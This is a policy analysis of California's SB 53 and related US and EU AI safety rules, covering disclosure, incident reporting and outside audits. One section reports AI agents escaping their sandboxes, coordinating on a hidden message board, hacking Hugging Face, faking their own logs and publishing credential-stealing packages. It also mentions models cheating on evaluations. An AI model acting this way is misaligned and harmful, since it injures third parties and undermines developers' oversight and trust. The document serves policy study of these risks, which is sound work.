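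| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general could make them by regulation | Only the legislature can, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |

Legislators also exempted risks posed by information already public in a similar form, and barred cities and counties from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

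Raising the revenue threshold did not address the complaint from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet that the bill ignored dangerous models from small companies. They quoted the working group's warning about measures of company size, and the two-company example suggests they had a point, since the model is equally dangerous in both cases. But their solution would have imposed the full paperwork on start-ups and missed any model trained with less than 10^26 operations. Extending only the safety framework requirement to smaller frontier developers might have been a better compromise, because a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations can probably afford to write down its precautions.

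Two less prominent changes may matter more. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protection, which the committee noted leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected, although they may be among the first to see a dangerous result. Legislators also limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but The Next Web reports that this triggered no duty to tell the state.

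### Trade secrets and security

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet argued that developers shouldn't have to disclose anything containing trade secrets, rather than have to justify each redaction. But almost any useful account of a safety test will be close to something commercially sensitive. If a developer could leave out such material without saying so, readers couldn't tell whether it had hidden a proprietary method or an embarrassing result. Requiring developers to describe each redaction gives readers some idea of what is missing.

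The working group answered that developers lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and can give more sensitive details to the government. That is sensible, but it leaves open who decides what is sensitive, and under SB 53 the developer does. SB 53 also lacks the clause in SB 1047 that would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies of a developer's records. The state could presumably seek the full text in a lawsuit, but it would first need a reason to sue. The law therefore seems to protect trade secrets well, and the greater danger is that developers will redact too much.

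The groups objected on security grounds to the summaries of internal risk that developers send to the state. They feared that criminals or foreign governments would steal these documents, and claimed that the working group had warned against "this level of disclosure". The passage they quoted doesn't support this claim. It recommends care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities, but states that developers can publish general details of risks without harming security. SB 53 requires only summaries and keeps them confidential.

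A weaker version of the objection holds up, because one state office will store sensitive information from several leading developers, making it an attractive target. The law tells the office to take "all necessary precautions" and to limit access to staff who need the information, but it doesn't specify a technical standard. The working group had assumed that the government could offer good information security. California could meet this concern by protecting the files properly. It would lose a lot by not collecting them, since the committee pointed out that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, when there is no transparency report to read.

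### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make a company speak, as well as its power to silence one. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that a disclosure law's chances depend heavily on which of three tests a judge uses:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
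- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest to pass. It allows the state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial statements if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

The working group relied on the language of the *Zauderer* test when it advised legislators on how to avoid constitutional trouble. That advice looks a little optimistic after a later case about another California law, AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, claiming that it compels speech and, as *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains,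 that it violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing the company to disclose trade secrets.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. He reasoned that the law's disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. But he used the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, and warned that xAI might still win. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's arguments at a hearing on 18 November. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, supported California in a brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that such laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

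SB 53 is harder to defend than AB 2013 because it requires developers to judge the chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, rather than state facts about where they got their data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has blocked a state law that made online services report on risks to children, partly because the law required businesses to give opinions about what was harmful. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* describes a similar split in November 2026, when the court allowed California to make companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risk. A catastrophic-risk assessment looks more like the financial-risk report than the emissions report.

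California can reasonably reply that SB 53 doesn't make anyone declare a product dangerous, and that developers set their own thresholds for what counts as a dangerous capability. In a 2024 case about social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could make companies disclose policies they already have. That would help California defend the requirement to publish safety frameworks, at least for companies that had written one before the law required it. The requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments is more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because the state defines the risk and the developer has to express a view on it. If a court struck that requirement down, the rest of SB 53 could survive, since the legislature made its provisions severable.

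### What disclosure costs

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a "paperwork error", and to a 15-day deadline that could expire before a company knew all the facts. The deadline is less of a problem than they suggested, because a developer can file a short report and amend it later. Their objection to the fine is fairer. The penalty depends on severity, but the good-faith defence covers only false statements, so a developer that forgets a required item has no guaranteed protection. A short period to correct clerical mistakes would have done little harm, but sixty days to correct any violation would be a bad idea, because a developer could hide a serious incident for weeks and still avoid a fine.

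OpenAI's letter raised a different concern, that large firms could absorb the cost but early-stage companies often could not. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by giving smaller developers only the basic duties. The concern applies more strongly to rules that require particular safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and stronger cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that similar measures had caused OpenAI "great cost and delays". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought such requirements could protect established developers from competition but might also be necessary. Writing a report about safeguards is much cheaper than building them, so the cost of building safeguards is a poor guide to the cost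 of a reporting rule, and vice versa.

The working group made the much stronger claim that the public could still learn more with "minimal, if any," harm to privacy, security, trade secrets, free expression or innovation. It acknowledged that transparency can conflict with these values, but it "strongly" believed that AI companies were not yet at the *Pareto frontier*, the point at which gaining more of one value means giving up some of another.

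The working group's evidence for this is thin. It cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. They averaged 47% on risks, 31% on measures to reduce those risks, and 15% on the effects of their models in use. These scores show that developers disclose little, but not that disclosing more would cost them little. A developer might score low because nobody has pressed it to publish, or because it has good commercial reasons not to. The working group also argued that companies already produce much of the information for internal use. That reduces the cost of collecting the information, but it doesn't address the commercial harm of letting competitors read it.

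The claim is still plausible for the disclosures in SB 53. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all published safety frameworks before the law required them, and presumably none of them would have done so if it were ruinous. Amodei's statement that Anthropic had stayed profitable while testing and disclosing its results also supports the claim, although he had an interest in saying so. But this evidence covers only what companies were already willing to publish. It can't show that further disclosure would be no more burdensome, and xAI's lawsuit suggests that at least one developer considers even a summary of its training data burdensome. The working group mostly assumed its conclusion, and it should have limited the claim to the kinds of disclosure developers had already tried.

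If SB 53 requires only what the main developers already did, its supporters can say that it burdens those companies little, but they must also concede that it gives the public little new information. Its main benefit is then to hold companies that disclosed less to the same standard and to stop the others from cutting back. Anthropic's case for the bill rested largely on that benefit, which seems real, though modest.

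### Whether publishing changes anything

*Transparency washing* is the charge that companies and legislators use disclosure as a substitute for making products safer. The working group took this charge seriously and accepted that publishing information doesn't by itself prevent or repair harm. It hoped that journalists, academics and campaigners would use the published documents to put pressure on developers, and it recommended a concrete plan for analysing the disclosures.

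SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable. A company that ignored its voluntary framework used to risk mainly bad publicity, but it can now be fined, and the employees most likely to notice the breach have legal protection if they report it. This is the best answer to the criticism that the law only requires disclosure, but it depends on the framework containing commitments specific enough for a breach to be identified.

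The same rule also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company that promises to delay any model that fails a particular test can be fined for releasing one, while a company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" has almost nothing to violate. SB 53 has no minimum standard to correct this, and the attorney general can't reject a framework for being too weak if it covers the required topics. Comparison between companies might help, since a vague framework would look bad beside a precise one, but only if customers, investors or officials care enough to act on the difference.

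Detecting a breach is also difficult. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework. It compares these laws to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves buyers to judge them. Disclosure is more limited for AI, because someone harmed by an AI-assisted biological attack may never have used the model, whereas an investor who dislikes a company's disclosures can refuse to buy its shares. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, made a similar complaint about self-assessment in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. She told CBS News that the industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

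Giving officials more detail can also make disclosure useful. Wiener's office contrasted SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, under which companies give their safety plans privately to a government agency. California's documents are more general, but anyone can read them. A state could require both a public summary and a detailed confidential version for officials. SB 53 requires a confidential submission only about companies' internal use of their models, and the state receives just a summary.

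## What have disclosure rules revealed so far in California and Europe?

The two most detailed studies of what AI developers publish date from 2025, before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they mainly show what companies disclosed voluntarily. The findings still matter because the law lets developers write their own frameworks and would allow most of the weaknesses the researchers found.

### How much the safety frameworks promise

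Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

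| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
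| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best existing practice combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The researchers deliberately chose an aspirational standard, taken from industries with decades of practice, so the median of 18% is less bad than it sounds. The bottom row is more informative. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That figure is probably a little generous, because taking the highest of 12 marks on every criterion also picks up any lenient marking, but it shows that companies could promise much more without inventing new provisions.

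The wording of the commitments matters more for enforcement than their number. Many companies qualified major decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate" and didn't make clear who would make the final decision. Several measured acceptable risk against what their competitors were doing, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a commitment. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Under SB 53, a company can be punished for breaching its framework, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove a breach of many of these commitments.

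Safeguards against loss of control were particularly weak. Most companies described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take. Almost none had a process for finding kinds of risk they had not already listed.

The researchers graded only the text of the frameworks, so the scores don't measure how careful a company is in practice. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third with 24%, to write its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had graded.

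KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development in certain circumstances. SB 53 permits such changes if the company publishes them and its reasons.

### What developers disclose about their models

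A framework describes what a company plans to do with any model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclosed about particular models, on matters from training data to social effects. The average was about 41, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. California's working group relied on the 2024 edition. Rishi Bommasani helped to lead both the index and the California report, so the two sources aren't independent of each other.

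The fall from 58 is hard to interpret. The researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Much of the improvement in 2024 had come from companies publishing new facts in reports they prepared for the index, but in 2025 several companies, including Anthropic, didn't submit one, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta 29, but a company could lose points under the new indicators without disclosing any less. Some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't.

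The evidence that companies disclose little is stronger than the evidence that they disclose less than before. Companies published many test results but seldom enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers couldn't tell how many answers a model had worked out and how many it had memorised. SB 53 won't change this much, because the risk summaries it requires don't have to include methods.

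The compulsory summaries should make more difference to large frontier developers that used to disclose very little. xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, neither company disclosed anything about the risks of its models or the steps it took to reduce them. xAI had a safety framework at the time, which shows that a framework can reveal little about an actual model.

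IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more open. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, reputation alone won't produce much more disclosure, which is an argument for a legal minimum.

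### The first dispute over compliance

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity, its first to reach that level. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

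OpenAI denied any violation. It said that the safeguards applied only to a high-risk model that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

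Disclosure let outsiders compare OpenAI's promise with its account of the release. But they couldn't settle the argument, because the evidence about the model's independence came from OpenAI's own tests and its staff's judgement. OpenAI also gave its explanation in the model's safety report rather than in a revised framework. If a company can decide what its framework means when it releases a model, the duty to follow the framework becomes much weaker. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

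Legislators know little more than the public about compliance in general. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An earlier critique from Stanford Law School, *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), had already argued that the law produces statements of intent, not verified compliance. But it appeared less than two weeks after the law took effect and assessed the law's text, not companies' conduct under it.

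### Europe's code of practice

European rules give officials more information and the public less. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

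The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into practical steps. Its transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, which the AI Office can ask to see. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models and asks their developers to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria and a risk report on each model. Signing is voluntary but has advantages. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that the European Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the code and has promised them "increased trust".

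OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI and Meta must still obey the Act, but Meta has to show some other way that it does.

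Kaplan's second complaint has some basis. The safety chapter, for instance, requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention. Other critics thought the code favoured developers. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had better access to the drafters than civil society did, and organisations of authors, musicians and other rights holders said the code failed to protect their work.

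Businesses also tried to delay the Act itself. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed changes that November, which led to the July 2026 amendment that delayed the rules for high-risk systems.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

The incident that tested both regimes began in May 2026, when OpenAI started training several research models that it didn't intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many copies of these models worked as agents on separate tasks in *sandboxes*, isolated environments without internet access. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They began leaving messages for each other there, and on 26 May one of them used the service to reach the internet.

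An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The staff who handled a later security alert did not realise its significance. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to delete the messages, and then resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. On 10 July, one found Hugging Face login details left exposed online. Over the next two days, agents used previously unknown software flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers and collect more credentials. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Some refused to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly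 unethical".

Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off several of the safeguards that protect its public products. It later calculated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

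On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had limited the outside researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they had agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. They therefore couldn't explain why OpenAI hadn't stopped after the warning signs in May, which was the most awkward question for the company.

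### Who had to be told

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code |
| Did the duty cover this incident? | No, according to a state official | Probably, on the Commission's non-binding interpretation |
| What OpenAI did | Disclosed the incident publicly, by choice | Reported it to the AI Office |
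| Could officials fine a developer for not reporting in July 2026? | Yes, if the duty applied | No, fines began on 2 August |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had compared the hack with the law's four categories and were less certain. No injury or catastrophic damage had come to light, so only the category for a model that deceives its developer could apply.

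The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, although KQED reported that it expressly covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, so Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion arguably didn't apply. In July they were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone, because nobody outside OpenAI knew if the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR report later showed that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so the case for deception is now stronger than it was when Snow testified.

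The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered an intrusion with limited financial harm far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" suggests that it did show a higher risk, but a court would probably hesitate to fine a developer for not concluding this within 15 days. It is also unclear whether the main model used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. The New York and Illinois laws, not yet in force, define a critical safety incident in the same way, so they would have left the same doubts.

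Even if SB 53 had applied, the state might have learned little. Developers must report only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. OpenAI voluntarily published far more. A wider definition of a reportable incident would have helped mainly by giving an earlier warning. If developers had to report any model that escaped their controls, a report on the events of late May would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the break-in.

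That assumes OpenAI would have recognised what it had seen, which the July confusion makes doubtful. It also depends on what companies choose to look for. LawAI points out that a company can limit what the state learns from its confidential summaries of internal-use risks by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

### Why the European report is weak evidence

OpenAI's report to the AI Office makes the European regime look better than California's, but LawAI attributes this partly to luck. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote the definition for finished AI products before adding the rules on models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a digital break-in might not count. Businesses have also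 complained that the definition is vague, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

The Commission has tried to close this gap by interpreting the reporting duty to include serious cybersecurity breaches, as the code does. Neither the Commission's guidelines nor the code binds a court. OpenAI had signed the code, so it would have found a narrow reading awkward to defend. Meta has more freedom to argue for one. This matters in practice because Meta disclosed a similar breakout days later, according to The Next Web.

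It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The main model in the attack was never on the European market. LawAI argues that the Act applied anyway, because agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July. Without Sol, OpenAI would have had a better argument for staying silent.

OpenAI's record on other incidents supports LawAI's caution. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report the incident. It also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. One report and one known omission are too few to judge a reporting system by, especially when the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone.

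### Investigation and reform

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He didn't need a critical safety incident to begin investigating. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Unlike METR and Redwood, Bonta can choose his questions without OpenAI's agreement. A subpoena isn't a finding that OpenAI broke any law, and the public may never see what OpenAI hands over.

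Newsom has also accepted that the reporting rules are too narrow. In September he ordered state agencies to work out how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the agencies' recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and much stronger powers over developers. The legislature hasn't yet acted on them.

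LawAI wants developers to report certain events whether or not they cause harm, including the theft of unreleased model weights, an autonomous cyberattack, and any case where a model gets around its developer's controls. A company can observe these events directly, but can only guess whether an incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI would also apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's models, including those below the computing threshold, and give the state power to demand records and examine the systems involved.

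The main difficulty with requiring companies to report every evasion of controls is that there could be so many reports that serious cases are missed, as California's working group warned. Arnold and Llerena note METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A narrower trigger might work better, such as a model reaching the internet or another organisation's systems without permission. That would exclude most cheating on tests but would have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in late May.

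## Should outside auditors check developers' safety work?

Developers write their own incident reports, a weakness these reports share with safety frameworks and risk summaries. Outside audits are the usual remedy. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and many AI safety groups supported some version of them, but they agree less than this suggests because people use "audit" to mean three different jobs.

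### Three jobs with one name

The dispute over whether OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards shows how compliance audits, adequacy assessments and model testing differ. In a *compliance audit*, an auditor would read OpenAI's framework, decide whether its rule on extra safeguards applied to this model, and check the company's records to see whether staff followed the rule. In an *adequacy assessment*, an assessor would judge whether the rule was good enough. The assessor might decide, for instance, that a model with dangerous hacking skills needs the safeguards even if it can't work independently for long. *Model testing* would measure how long the model could work alone.

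Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the first two jobs to marking an essay. A teacher can see at a glance whether a student answered the question, but judging the argument takes much longer. Compliance audits are cheaper for the same reason, and they reveal less. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois law, pointed out that a company could do everything its framework promised, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something risky (quoted in Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

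| Law or bill | Outsider checks compliance | Outsider judges adequacy | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No | n/a |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No | No | n/a |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Yes | Yes | Every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Yes | No | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Yes | Yes | Compliance yearly, adequacy at least every six months |

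None of the three state laws requires outside testing of models. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor could run tests, because it would propose its own methods and have access to the developer's systems. But the bill doesn't expressly require an outside test of each model before release.

### How the audit clause fared in three states

California legislators tried twice to require outside audits, in the vetoed SB 1047 and in an earlier version of SB 53. The SB 53 requirement would not have started until 2030, giving the young auditing industry time to grow.

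California returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes SB 813 as a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 as registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. As described, the laws should help create a supply of auditors, but they don't require frontier developers to hire one.

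New York Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act with a memo listing four things AI companies should do, including having a third party review their safety plans. The bill as introduced had a narrower requirement for yearly compliance audits, with reports to the attorney general. The final law has no audit requirement, but accounts differ on when it was removed. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* still listed audits when the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York passed the requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

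MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) compares the versions provision by provision and attributes the loss of the audit requirement to an amendment that came before Governor Kathy Hochul's changes. Its account is the most detailed and probably the most reliable. If it is right, Hochul's rewrite did not remove the audit requirement, although it weakened the bill by cutting the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million and by removing a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

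The rewrite was a compromise. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders strengthened her proposal before she signed. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. It also gained an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, that can write further rules on reporting and publication. The office could use that power to demand more information from developers, but probably not to order audits.

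Illinois legislators kept the audit clause in SB 315. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress objected to the audits. Legislators made some concessions, one of which moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5.

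### What an Illinois auditor will do

A large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 would need an auditor by about the start of April 2029.

The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result.

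The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the auditor to state in a report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list everyone who took part and any conflicts of interest.

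The audit covers the act's whole section on frameworks and disclosure, though news reports often describe it as a check on whether a company follows its own framework. An auditor should therefore also check that the framework addresses all ten required topics, that the transparency reports contain what they should, and that the company has sent the state its summaries of internal-use risks. The audit doesn't directly cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in a different section. This gap is strange because an auditor with access to internal records would be well placed to find incidents a company had failed to report.

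Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If officials ask to see the report, the developer can still make the redactions the act permits, so the state may never see the full findings unless it sues.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, for failing to have the audit done. The audit clause itself sets no penalty for a bad result, but an auditor's report that a company ignored its framework would give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. Detecting such breaches was the main difficulty with enforcing SB 53. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, which would let them correct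 problems before anyone has to publish them.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies by what they earned and spent over the previous three years. A large developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, and the auditor wouldn't need a licence. Very large developers would need that audit and also continuous assessment by a licensed independent verification organization.

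These tiers cover some companies that the Illinois law does not. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue is exempt from the Illinois audit, but it would need one under the FRONTIER Act if it had spent $1 billion. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything and still avoid the strictest tier because it had no revenue. He would apply that tier to any company that passes either threshold. The same change would make sense for the tier below, which has the same flaw.

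A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verification organizations. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would check that developers had fixed problems. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. An organization could lose its licence for departing from its plan, losing its independence or letting its methods become obsolete.

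Once hired, the organization would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment would cover models the developer uses only internally, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

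The organization would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks warranted it. If it concluded that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

If a regular report identified a deficiency, the timetable would be:

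1. The organization sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the organization in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the organization gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

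The developer would have to respond to the recommendations, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to adopt them. It could be fined up to $1 million a day for failures such as not hiring a verification organization, refusing access or misrepresenting the findings. A developer that refused access for 30 days could owe $30 million, far more than in Illinois, but one that cooperated fully and then rejected the recommendations might owe nothing. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action". Those rules might require developers to act on the recommendations, although the phrase could also refer to action against the verification organization.

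If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the finding to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then restrict the AI model. The bill gives officials few options between an exchange of letters and an emergency order. Fathom (2026), which developed the verification approach and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early.

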